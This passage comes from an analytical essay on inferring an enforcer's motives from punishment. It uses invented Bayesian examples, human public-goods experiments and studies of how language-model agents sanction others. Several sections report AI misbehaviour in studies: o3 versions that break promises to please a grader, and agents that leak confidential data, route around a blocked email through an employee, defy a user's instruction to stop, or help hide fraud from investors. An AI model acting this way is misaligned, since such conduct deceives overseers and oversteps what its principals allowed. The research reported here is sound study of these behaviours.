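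Participants rated how much an authority cared about justice on a seven-point scale. When the act was seriously harmful, they rated an authority that punished it about 2.4 points higher than one that did nothing. When the act was harmless, they rated the punisher about 1.2 points lower than an authority that did nothing. Most of the 2.4-point difference arose because ratings fell sharply for authorities that ignored a serious harm. Punishing the harm changed the ratings only a little, probably because participants expected an authority to punish it.

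This matters for Hart's test. An enforcer's modest deduction for a real breach may be only weak evidence of a good motive, since many observers expected it anyway. They may learn more when an enforcer lets an obvious breach pass.

The 2025 paper reports three preregistered experiments with 1,254 people in total. In one of its six invented societies, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. The first experiment found much the same as the 2023 study. Participants rated punishers about 2.2 points higher than non-punishers on caring about justice when the act was harmful, and about 1.5 points lower when it was harmless. They also thought an authority that punished a harmless act was biased against the target, and one that ignored a harmful act was biased in the target's favour.

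Participants inferred more about an act from whether it was punished when the story said the authority cared about justice. In that case, they rated acts the authority punished about 1.3 points more wrong than acts it let pass. The difference was about half as large when the story said the authority didn't particularly care about justice.

The second experiment varied whether the authority was the target's ally, its competitor or neither. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor left it unpunished, although one of the two comparisons fell just short of statistical significance. The third experiment varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. The more its choice went against its interests, the more participants thought it cared about justice and the less selfish they thought it was. They also thought authorities that responded unjustly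 were more selfish, which the model did not predict.

Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to the first experiment and used it to predict how beliefs would change in the other two. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 for the justice motive and 0.90 for bias, compared with 0.45 and 0.81 for simple regressions that used only the harm to the target.

These results show how people interpret punishment, not whether they interpret it correctly. The authorities were fictional, so there was no true motive to compare the answers with. Radkani and colleagues also say that an observer's idea of how authorities choose need not be accurate. All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States.

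The justice motive also differs slightly from acceptance in Hart's sense. Participants rated how much the authority cared about "justice and acting fairly", but someone can accept a rule without any moral view of it. In the model, concern for proportion is also the mark of a good motive. If metanorms set the right amount of punishment, a harsh authority could score lower on the justice motive for disregarding a metanorm while fully accepting the rule that the target broke.

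The target in these stories also always did what the authority punished it for. Punishing a harmless act is the closest equivalent to docking a colleague that labelled everything, but the stories include nothing like a faulty log. To infer anything about the enforcer, an observer has to apply the same Bayesian reasoning to different hypotheses.

### Three explanations of the enforcer's deductions

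This example and its probabilities are invented. An observer considers three hypotheses about the enforcer: it accepts the labelling rule, it is hostile to the colleagues it docks, or it imposes sanctions because its operator prompted it to be strict about labels. The observer thinks these equally likely, so each starts with a probability of one third.

The enforcer then docks a week's allowance for the missing label on the four-second job. The observer thinks that an enforcer that accepted the rule would respond this harshly to such a minor breach with probability 0.3. For a hostile enforcer the probability is 0.5, and for a prompted one it is also 0.5. Since the priors are equal they cancel out, and the probability that the enforcer accepts the rule becomes

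0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.23.

The fall in the probability of acceptance from 0.33 to 0.23 is modest. By the same figures, an enforcer that accepts the rule would respond more mildly with probability 0.7, and the other two enforcers would do so with probability 0.5 each. A milder response would therefore have raised the probability of acceptance to 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.41.

Now take the second deduction separately, with each hypothesis back at 0.33. The enforcer has read the labels and docks the colleague anyway. The observer gives this a probability of only 0.02 if the enforcer accepts the rule, which leaves a little room for motives such as deterring others. If the enforcer is hostile the probability is 0.4. If the operator prompted it, the probability is 0.1, because an operator who asks for strictness about labels is not asking for this. The probability of acceptance becomes

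0.02 / (0.02 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.04.

On these numbers, docking the wrong colleague is much worse evidence that the agent accepts the rule than docking the right one too heavily. The misdirected deduction favours hostility over acceptance by 20 to 1, and the excessive one by 5 to 3.

The second ratio assumes that the enforcer knows the colleague complied. If the observer suspects that the log lost a label and raises the 0.02 to 0.1, the probability of acceptance rises from 0.04 to 0.17.

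### Why it matters which rules the observer knows about

Suppose the observer adds a fourth hypothesis, that the enforcer was objecting to a breach of a different rule it accepts, such as its private rule against running long jobs at the busiest hour. The four hypotheses start out equally likely, at 0.25 each. If the fourth is true, the observer gives the second deduction a probability of 0.4.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the second deduction | Result with three hypotheses | Result with four |
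|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the labelling rule | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Hostile to its targets | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Prompted to sanction | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Accepts a different rule | 0.4 | not considered | 0.43 |

The deduction only slightly lowers the probability that the enforcer accepts some rule, from 0.5 to (0.02 + 0.4) / 0.92, or about 0.46. An observer who had never thought of the busy-hour rule would be fairly confident, given the same deduction, that the enforcer was hostile.

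Some of this change comes from giving the new hypothesis a quarter of the prior probability. If the observer thinks private rules are rare, starts the new hypothesis at 0.05 and divides the rest equally among the other three, the probability that the enforcer accepts some rule is only 0.14. The choice between these priors depends on what the observer has seen of the enforcer before. An observer who has heard it complain about long jobs at noon has good reason to start higher than 0.05.

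Seeing more deductions of the same kind would not help the observer tell hostility from acceptance of a different rule, because the deduction has a probability of 0.4 under either explanation. The observer has to find out what the docked colleagues have in common. If they all ran long jobs at noon, and the enforcer leaves everyone else alone, hostility becomes less likely.

Another experiment by Radkani and colleagues shows how much people's beliefs about an act affect what they conclude about the person who punishes it. Participants watched an authority harshly punish four people for daxing, on four consecutive days. One group had read that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless, and neither had read anything about the authority's motives. After the fourth punishment, the two groups still differed by about 2 points on how wrong daxing was, and had come to differ by about 1.7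 points on how much the authority cared about justice. A third group, who knew nothing about daxing but had read that the authority was just, ended up close to the first group on both questions. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe says that observers can reach different conclusions even when "nobody disagrees about the facts".

The enforcer's colleagues can all read the same log and agree on who labelled what, but those who know about the busy-hour rule will still judge the enforcer differently from those who don't.

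### Applying the model to AI agents

People may start with different priors about an AI agent than about a human authority. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found in five studies that people viewed an AI more favourably than a human in the role of upholding someone else's rules, because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* describes eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, in which people attributed less prejudice to an algorithm than to a human. But Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found the opposite in four studies, so it's hard to say what prior a typical observer would have.

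The prior affects who gets the blame. Suppose the observer returns to the three original hypotheses but gives hostility a prior of only 0.1, on the grounds that machines don't hold grudges, and divides the rest equally between the other two. The second deduction then lowers the probability of acceptance from 0.45 to about 0.10, and the operator's prompt becomes the most likely cause of the deduction by a small margin.

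It is also unclear which priors would be accurate. Retaliation is an obvious motive to suspect in a person, but according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the punishment that language-model agents received in one round of a public goods game was almost uncorrelated with the punishment they dealt in the next.

The model also assumes that the punisher weighs benefits and drawbacks. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small language model, as it moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated how much the agent valued each position and used a softmax rule to predict its moves. On moves not used for fitting, the predictions were right 29% of the time when the agent had to move without reasoning first and 45% of the time when it reasoned,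 compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. The same method predicted an optimal planner's moves much better, so the method is probably not the whole problem. Larger models may behave more consistently, and finding a key is very different from docking an allowance, but the result is a reason not to take the softmax assumption for granted.

Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the agent chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. If a person reads the labels, sees that they are all there and docks the colleague anyway, we suspect malice. An AI agent that does the same might instead have failed to use what it had just read. To allow for this, an observer should perhaps set the probability that an agent that accepts the rule would make the second deduction somewhat higher than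 0.02.

Even with a complete record of an agent's behaviour, an observer would still need to make assumptions about how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The enforcer might want to hurt compliant colleagues and be good at it, or it might want every job to carry a label and be terrible at choosing whom to dock. Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right one, because for any sensible explanation there is another of about the same complexity in which the agent wants the opposite and chooses actions that work against what it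 wants.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that behaviour alone can never prove that an AI intends to be unfair, because any behaviour is compatible with an intention to be fair. They define an AI as intending to be fair if, according to its own model of the world, its decisions would have had the same expected utility had the person affected belonged to a different group.

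Both results are about what an observer can establish without further assumptions. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions about how others plan. The softmax rule is an assumption of this kind. It may be roughly right for a human judge, and it might be for some AI agents, but that would need checking.

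A punisher may also choose a sanction for the impression it will make. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) adds a term for this to the punisher's utility. The term is the probability that observers will form the impression the punisher wants, multiplied by how much the punisher cares about those observers. It can explain why people in one experiment were less willing to punish for a small payment than for nothing, since taking the money would make them look selfish. Concern for appearances could also make an enforcer's record misleading. If an enforcer wanted to look fair, it would choose proportionate sanctions while someone was watching, and an observer who left out the extra term would infer a strong justice motive.

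In training, AI agents have an audience of this kind in the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. A model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two goals by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other describes the reverse. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task means breaking a promise.

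The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded, and observers could not have learned this by watching it keep its promises.

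A developer could test the enforcer's motive by comparing two copies of it, which nobody can do with a human judge. One copy would learn from its documents that graders reward frequent deductions, and the other that they reward restraint. If only the first copy then docked colleagues that had labelled everything, it would probably be acting more to please a grader than to enforce labelling or a private rule about busy hours. If both copies docked the same colleagues by the same amounts, that explanation would lose most of its support, but the enforcer could still be hostile or accept a different rule.

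## Over-punishment and proportionality

In the invented example, the enforcer's first deduction took a week's allowance for a label missing from a four-second job. This lowered the probability that the enforcer accepts the labelling rule from 0.33 to 0.23. Whether a real observer should change their mind by that much depends partly on what makes the deduction too heavy.

Ordinal proportionality concerns how an enforcer's sanctions compare with one another. Worse breaches draw heavier sanctions, and breaches that are about equally bad draw about the same. Absolute proportionality concerns each sanction by itself, and requires it to fit its breach. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch draws a similar distinction for criminal sentences, though he calls the second kind "cardinal". Suppose four enforcers respond to the same three breaches:

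| Breach | Moderate enforcer | Strict enforcer | Flat enforcer | Reversed enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label on a four-second job | 1 minute | 1 week | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| No label on a day-long job | 1 day | 2 weeks | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| False label that charges the job to another team | 1 week | 4 weeks | 1 week | 1 week |

The strict enforcer's deductions are much too heavy, but they increase with the seriousness of the breach. The flat enforcer deducts the same amount for every breach, and the reversed enforcer deducts the most for the least serious. An observer who has seen only a week's deduction for a four-second job can't tell whether the enforcer is strict or flat, because assessing ordinal proportionality requires at least two sanctions to compare.

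### Why the order matters more than the amount

Judging whether a sanction is proportionate in absolute terms requires a standard, and reasonable people choose different ones. In the public goods game, a player who keeps k tokens gains 0.6k. Each deduction point removes three tokens, so 0.2k points cancel the gain. The other three players each lose 0.4k, or 1.2k in total, and it takes 0.4k points to match that loss. If a player keeps all 20 tokens, the right sanction is four points under the first standard and eight under the second. An observer who prefers the first will think that eight points is double the proper penalty. Both standards still rank offenders in the same way, since each requires more points for a player who kept more.

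Hart's account also gives a reason to look at how sanctions are ordered by severity. If an enforcer treats deviation as its reason for a sanction, a larger deviation should normally be a stronger reason and produce a heavier sanction. Accepting the labelling rule does not determine how many minutes the penalty for a missing label should last, which is a question for metanorms.

In the invented example, the observer again begins with equal probabilities for acceptance, hostility and an operator's prompt. The enforcer then docks two colleagues, and takes less from the one with the worse breach. If the enforcer accepts the rule, the observer gives this reversal a probability of 0.1, which allows for a slip or an unusual view of the breaches. If the enforcer is hostile or merely prompted, the amounts it deducts may have little to do with the breaches, so the observer gives the reversal a probability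 of 0.5. The probability of acceptance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.09, well below the 0.23 that followed the excessive deduction.

The 0.1 is based on the assumption that the enforcer and the observer mostly agree about which breaches are worse, but they may not. An enforcer might deduct more for short jobs because there are thousands of them and nobody can trace them later. An observer can check for this by asking the enforcer to rank some breaches before it has anyone to sanction, and then comparing its deductions with that ranking.

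A flat schedule is weaker evidence against acceptance than a reversed one. Many towns charge the same parking fine for ten minutes over the limit as for two hours, and a warden who issues these fines may fully accept the parking rules. An agent that uses a flat schedule still distinguishes a breach from no breach. It may also be giving the same penalty for worse breaches because a week is the most it can dock.

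### Whether severity shows how much a rule matters

Deducting a week for a four-second job could also suggest the opposite, that the enforcer cares about labels more than anyone else in the group, because people often punish most heavily what they care about most. In the model of Radkani and colleagues, an authority that cares about justice dislikes excessive punishment, but one that thought missing labels were terrible would not consider a week excessive.

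If the severity of a sanction measures how much a rule matters to an agent, it should rise with how bad the agent judges the breach to be. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. Six language models considered a witness to a crime at one of four levels of severity. For assault, these ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones. The models answered yes or no to whether reporting the crime was right, whether people do report it, and whether they themselves would. For all six, reporting became more common as the crimes got worse. The models were also strict, with median rates above 0.9 for saying that reporting was right, and their own decisions were closer to these answers than to their predictions about people. So a model can be strict and still rank breaches, as the strict enforcer in the table does.

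*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. On average, however, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious.

However, an agent's penalties can differ from what its judgements would suggest. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports on healthcare decisions about patients who smoked, drank, took drugs or ate badly. Models and people agreed almost completely about how responsible the patients were for their behaviour, but the models refused to act on those judgements. Someone who looked only at the consequences the models chose would have underestimated how much responsibility they assigned to the patients.

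Another difficulty is that models may use only a few points on a scale. In an experiment from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two models, Claude and GPT-4o, evaluated a person who had made either a statistical judgement or an egalitarian one, and could then give that person up to 30 cents. Claude rated the person who made the statistical judgement at or near the maximum for both immorality and incompetence, while GPT-4o's ratings were similar to people's. People used the whole range of payments, but both models gave either nothing or 15 cents. Because the models used only two amounts, their payments could show whether they disapproved but very little about how strongly.

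The severity reading therefore works better for comparing one agent's penalties for different violations. If the enforcer docks a week for a missing label and a minute for everything else, labels probably matter a great deal to it. If it also docks a week for a late status report and for deleting a colleague's data, the penalty for a missing label is little evidence of how much labels matter to it.

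### A game with only one penalty

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of punishment by people and language models, uses a third-party punishment game in which one player divides 30 points with another. The split is either equal or favours the first player, from 16:14 up to 20:10. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or punish the first player by giving up between zero and nine points, depending on the round. Each observer sees all 60 combinations of split and cost. Punishment leaves the second player's earnings unchanged and always cuts the first player's to zero, which makes severity hard to study.

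The study compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated agents, divided equally among four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version), o3-mini (January 2025), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025). Each agent received a description of a real participant, including age, gender and scores on psychological questionnaires. The models punished more often than people. People punished more as the split became less equal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' rate of punishment jumped between the 15:15 and 16:14 splits, then stayed high and roughly flat up to 20:10. The models were also less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose.

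This looks like the flat enforcer, but a strict one could have produced the same record. An agent that wanted to take two points from a player who proposed 16:14 and ten from one who proposed 20:10 could not do so in this game. If it preferred excessive punishment to none, it would punish both, and its record would be flat. The study measures how often agents punish, so it can't show whether they would vary the severity if they could.

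The game provides a little more evidence about absolute proportionality. In a 16:14 split, the first player takes one point more than an equal share and is penalized 16 points. In a 20:10 split, the player takes five extra points and is penalized 20. The penalty is 16 times the excess in the mildest case and four times in the worst. People who accepted a 16:14 split may have cared about equal shares but thought the only available penalty was absurd. The models seldom showed this restraint. But points are worth nothing to them, and each was playing the part of a particular person, so the result doesn't directly show how severely an agent would itself choose to enforce a rule.

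Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were after seeing each split. Asking for these ratings increased punishment more in three of the models than in people, and by about as much in o3-mini as in people. A separate group of people who solved simple sums instead did not punish more. Whatever the ratings changed in the models, the split and the rule against unequal shares stayed the same, so an observer would have been wrong to take the extra punishment as a sign of greater commitment to fairness.

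The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the price and behaved more like people overall. All four models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, and given this trend, newer models may not punish in the same way.

Other designs have similar restrictions. In the experiments of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the only sanction is removal from the platform. Agents can choose how much to punish in the public goods game of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, but they gave a disproportionate share of punishment points to high contributors, so the sanctions were misdirected and their severity did not match the offence.

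### How harsh models expect other people to be

Some evidence about harshness concerns what models expect of others. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormReact, a dataset built from 450 everyday situations in which someone breaks a social norm, such as a coworker taking credit for another person's work. In an online survey, 871 people were asked how observers would respond and how they should. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender, informing an authority, staying away and offering praise. The observer could be a close friend or relative, an acquaintance, or a stranger.

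People expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of cases, acquaintances in 38%, and those close to the offender in 22%. Rai and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller models with downloadable weights. Overall, the models predicted sanctions, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, where people expected inaction. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards open confrontation, while people still favoured restraint. The three larger models and one of the smaller ones did shift towards inaction for strangers.

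These harsh predictions do not seem to come from harsh moral judgements. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them less wrong. Models also tended to predict near-certain enforcement once the observer's emotions were moderately strong, while people's expectations rose more gradually.

NormReact measures models' predictions about other people, and a model that expects harshness from others need not be harsh itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found a large gap in the opposite direction between models' predictions about people and their own decisions. The models expected people to report crimes less often than the models said they would themselves. The human answers in NormReact don't record actual behaviour either. Rai and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how much others punish. If so, the models'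 expectations are even further from how people actually behave.

Still, an agent's expectations might influence its own sanctions. Hart allows that people may accept a rule because they wish to do as others do. An enforcer might choose penalties for the same reason. If it believed that most groups punish missing labels severely, it might dock a week in a sincere attempt to do the same. It would then be wrong about the group's metanorm while still accepting the labelling rule.

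### Whether agents choose a milder response

A better way to test how severely an agent chooses to punish is to offer it several responses to the same wrongdoing and see which it picks. Research on agents that report their users or employers comes close to this. An agent that discovers fraud could object, refuse to continue, tell someone inside the company, or contact a regulator or journalist. Each response usually has worse consequences for the wrongdoer than the one before.

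*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the order explicit for reports about the organisation that makes or deploys an agent, with three levels: internal compliance, an independent auditor and a regulator. The agent starts with internal compliance unless the matter is urgent, and can go higher if that fails. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Its sanctions rise from warnings through limits on activity to suspension and bans, and serious violations carry more weight. Building in these steps may improve enforcement, but it makes an agent's graded sanctions weaker evidence about the agent, because the designers chose the grading.

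Some tests count only severe sanctions. SnitchBench, by the developer Theo Browne, gives models evidence of wrongdoing and tools for reporting it. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* (July 2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 80%. The grading instructions that the programmer Simon Willison quotes exclude internal emails and warnings to the user, so the 100% rate doesn't show whether the agent tried anything milder first.

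Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, found that giving an agent more tools and a detailed workflow, and so more obvious alternatives, made whistleblowing less common. A more complex task also reduced it, while a prompt that urged the agent to act morally increased it substantially. Their definition, which Slavkovik and colleagues quote, includes unrequested reports to a company's own compliance team as well as to the government or media, so a lower rate does not by itself show that agents shifted from outside reports to internal ones.

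The choice between the two is clearer in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduces a tool that uses one AI agent to stage scenarios for another. In one set of scenarios, models worked as agents in fictional companies and found wrongdoing in the files. They were much more likely to report it when acting autonomously towards a goal that the wrongdoing threatened. When they expected to report back to a user, they usually told only the user. If the company's leaders appeared uninvolved, models preferred to raise the matter internally, and contacted outside authorities only when the leaders were clearly implicated. This is roughly what we would expect of an agent that saves its most severe response for cases where a milder one would fail.

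The models also sometimes tried to report conduct that the files explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, though less often than real wrongdoing. Anthropic thinks this supports the idea that the models were partly playing a role in a story where whistleblowing made sense. Suggestive remarks, such as a warning that a regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect on only two of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

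*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent at an AI company finds that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The agent can raise this with colleagues and leaders, and earlier internal complaints have worked. Across 13 newer models with 20 runs each, the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three runs, six models did so in one run each, and the other six never did. Many of the remaining runs included internal complaints or attempts to preserve evidence.

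The count leaves out agents that got a person to act for them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 complained internally and tried to email outside auditors. After that email was blocked, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed them using particular models, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

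In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5's severity varied from run to run although the wrongdoing stayed the same. The model works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that he is hiding from investors. In one run it refused to send the investors a misleading notice. In another it sent the notice and helped remove the payment from the records. In a third it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, passed information to the lawyer handling the closure, and later warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. It could have refused in every run. OpenAI's published rules for its models also include a metanorm that forbids "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality".

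The second run makes it harder to take the third as evidence of strong commitment to a rule against fraud, unless the model had failed to recognise the fraud.

### Causes of harshness other than motives

An agent may also be harsh because of how developers taught it to recognise breaches. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) asked some people factual questions, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive, and asked others whether the dog broke a rule against aggressive dogs. The factual answers implied more violations than people found when asked about the rule directly. Models trained on the factual answers also flagged more violations than models trained on the direct judgements. These models were simple classifiers, not agents, but developers could make the same mistake with the enforcer by training it on records of whether a label field was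 empty. It might then never learn that people overlook a missing label on a four-second job.

Emotional language may also cause over-punishment. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered the small model Qwen3-4B towards particular emotions, either by describing the emotion in a prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. When the prompt described anger, the model gambled more, even when the safe option was worth more on average. Anger tends to increase risk-taking in people too. If angry language also affects how agents punish, an enforcer that had just read a colleague's furious messages might impose a larger penalty for the same missing label.

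If causes like these are common, agents that accept a rule will often over-punish. Suppose the observer now thinks an accepting enforcer would dock a week with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same as under the other two explanations. Seeing the week docked then leaves the observer's probability of acceptance at 0.33, where it started.

A general push towards harshness makes every sanction heavier without changing their order, so the order is less easily distorted than the severity. But an enforcer trained only on whether a breach occurred has had little chance to learn that some breaches are worse than others, and may impose the same penalty for all of them. That could explain equal penalties, but not lighter penalties for worse breaches.

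### Undoing the harm and hurting the offender

Sanctions of similar severity can also have different aims. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon (2025) distinguish person-oriented punishments, which are meant to harm the recipient, from action-oriented ones, which are meant to undo the harmful act. For example, docking a colleague's allowance is person-oriented, while making the colleague add the missing label and compensate the project that lost track of its computing time is action-oriented.

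In three studies, Mott and Solomon found that people take these punishments to send different messages. People thought that a recipient of action-oriented punishment was more likely to change for the better. When a recipient got one kind of punishment but thought it was the other, people based their predictions on what the recipient believed. An enforcer that docked a colleague exactly the amount lost because of the missing label, without telling it why, might therefore lose the benefit of choosing a fitting amount.

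These studies concern what people infer about the person punished, but the distinction also helps with inferences about the punisher. The harm determines the size of an action-oriented sanction, so worse breaches require more repair. Hostility is a poor explanation for such a sanction, because an enforcer that wanted to hurt a colleague would have little reason to stop once the label was in place. Agents in the game used by Liu and colleagues could not impose this kind of sanction, since they could take everything from the unfair player but could not give any of it to the player who had received too little.

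A preference for repair does not by itself show that an enforcer accepts a rule. An enforcer that quietly added every missing label itself would undo the harm, but it might only want tidy records, and it would not meet Hart's test because it criticised no one. An enforcer that told the colleague to add the label, explained that the rule required it, and imposed no penalty would give better evidence of acceptance than one that docked the colleague's allowance for the week and left the job unlabelled.

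## Punishing those who cooperate

The enforcer's second deduction would have been disproportionate at any size, because the colleague had labelled everything. In the public goods game, some people similarly pay to punish the players who gave the most, even though they can see exactly what the others gave. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, which they define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

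### Students in sixteen cities

Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found that a punishment stage raised contributions. Herrmann and colleagues ran theirs with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Bonn, Chengdu, Istanbul and Muscat. They recruited students of similar age and social background, most of whom did not know one another, to make the groups comparable. Each group played for real money, both with and without the punishment stage.

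Students in every city punished free riders, and the amount differed only modestly between cities. In Boston, students spent an average of 0.96 points punishing a player who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 points punishing one who had given 11 to 20 less. Antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied far more. Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham had very little of it, and Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most. In some cities, students punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders.

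The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities. Boston had the least antisocial punishment and Muscat the most.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

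Over the ten rounds, contributions fell almost everywhere without punishment but held steady or rose with it, though at very different levels across cities. Students gave more overall with punishment than without it in 11 of the 16 cities, and the other five showed no significant change. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (the rank correlation is −0.90).

This seems to be partly because free riders had less to gain from reforming. In all but one city, students who gave less than average and were punished gave more in the next round, but the increase was smallest where antisocial punishment was common. Someone who expects to be punished whether they give 20 tokens or none may as well keep the tokens. Among groups that started at the same level, each extra point of antisocial punishment went with about 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per player in later rounds,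 or 1.3 fewer when Herrmann and colleagues compared groups within the same city. Each extra point spent punishing free riders went with about 0.5 more.

These are correlations, and low giving may partly cause antisocial punishment as well as result from it. In cities where students gave little in the first round, before any punishment, they later spent more on antisocial punishment.

Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. There was less of it where the norm of contributing was strong, though we might expect more there if punishing a full contributor were just a clumsy way of enforcing that norm.

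However, the definition also covers some cases that are not very antisocial. It includes a student who gives 5 tokens and punishes another who gave 5, though the target is close to being a free rider. The punisher may want everyone to give more. Herrmann and colleagues consider this possibility, and note that in most cities people received less antisocial punishment the more they gave. Wanting everyone to give more cannot explain why anyone would punish a player who gave all 20 tokens.

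### Possible motives

Revenge is the explanation with the most direct support. Herrmann and colleagues found that, across all the cities, students who received more punishment in one round dealt out more antisocial punishment in the next, allowing for contributions. When they analysed each city separately, the link was clear in seven, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven.

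Players cannot see who punished whom, so a free rider who wants revenge has to guess, and the high contributors are the most likely punishers. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* notes that players in this position cannot target their revenge precisely. Other designs leave less room for revenge. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) reshuffled their 118 players after every round, which makes it hard to retaliate against anyone in particular. They also used groups of twelve to see more clearly who punishes the highest contributors. They call the punishment of unduly self-sacrificing players the Justine effect.

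A vengeful punisher is responding to an earlier punishment and uses the target's contribution only to guess who imposed it. So revenge is no evidence that the punisher accepts a norm of contributing. It even counts against acceptance if the punisher had been free riding, since on Shapiro's account people who accept a rule don't retaliate against those who criticize them for breaking it. The case is less clear for a student who gave 15 tokens and was punished anyway. They might strike back because they think nobody should punish a person who gives 15, and so may be enforcing a metanorm.

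Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue from laboratory and real-world evidence that people also often punish to equalise their payoffs with the target's or to end up ahead. The game makes this easy, because each punishment point improves the punisher's position relative to the target by two tokens, though it worsens it by one token relative to each of the other players.

A punisher driven by rivalry may target either free riders or contributors. Suppose three players give 20, 10 and 0 tokens, and the punisher gives 10. The project pays everyone 16, so the three earn 16, 26 and 36, and the punisher earns 26. If the punisher wants to catch up with whoever is ahead, it will punish the free rider, as someone who accepted a norm of contributing would, but for being ahead rather than for breaking the norm. If it wants to extend its lead, it will punish the player who gave everything.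 *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* reports a similar mix of targets in a game where players could steal. Participants in India punished both partners who had stolen and partners who had not, but they punished thieves more when the theft had left the participants worse off than the thief.

Other punishers seem to resent generosity itself. In *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, Parks and Stone (2010) set out to study how people treat members who abuse a shared good. They were surprised to find that participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and used little. According to Scientific American's description of the game, a computer controlled these generous players. Two follow-up studies found the same thing and ruled out the explanation that the generous member seemed confused or unpredictable.

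A fourth study suggested that some participants wanted the generous member out because they thought the member was setting an undesirable standard, and others because they thought the member was breaking a rule. According to WSU News, the university's news service, participants often said "the person is making me look bad" or that the person was breaking the rules, and occasionally suspected ulterior motives.

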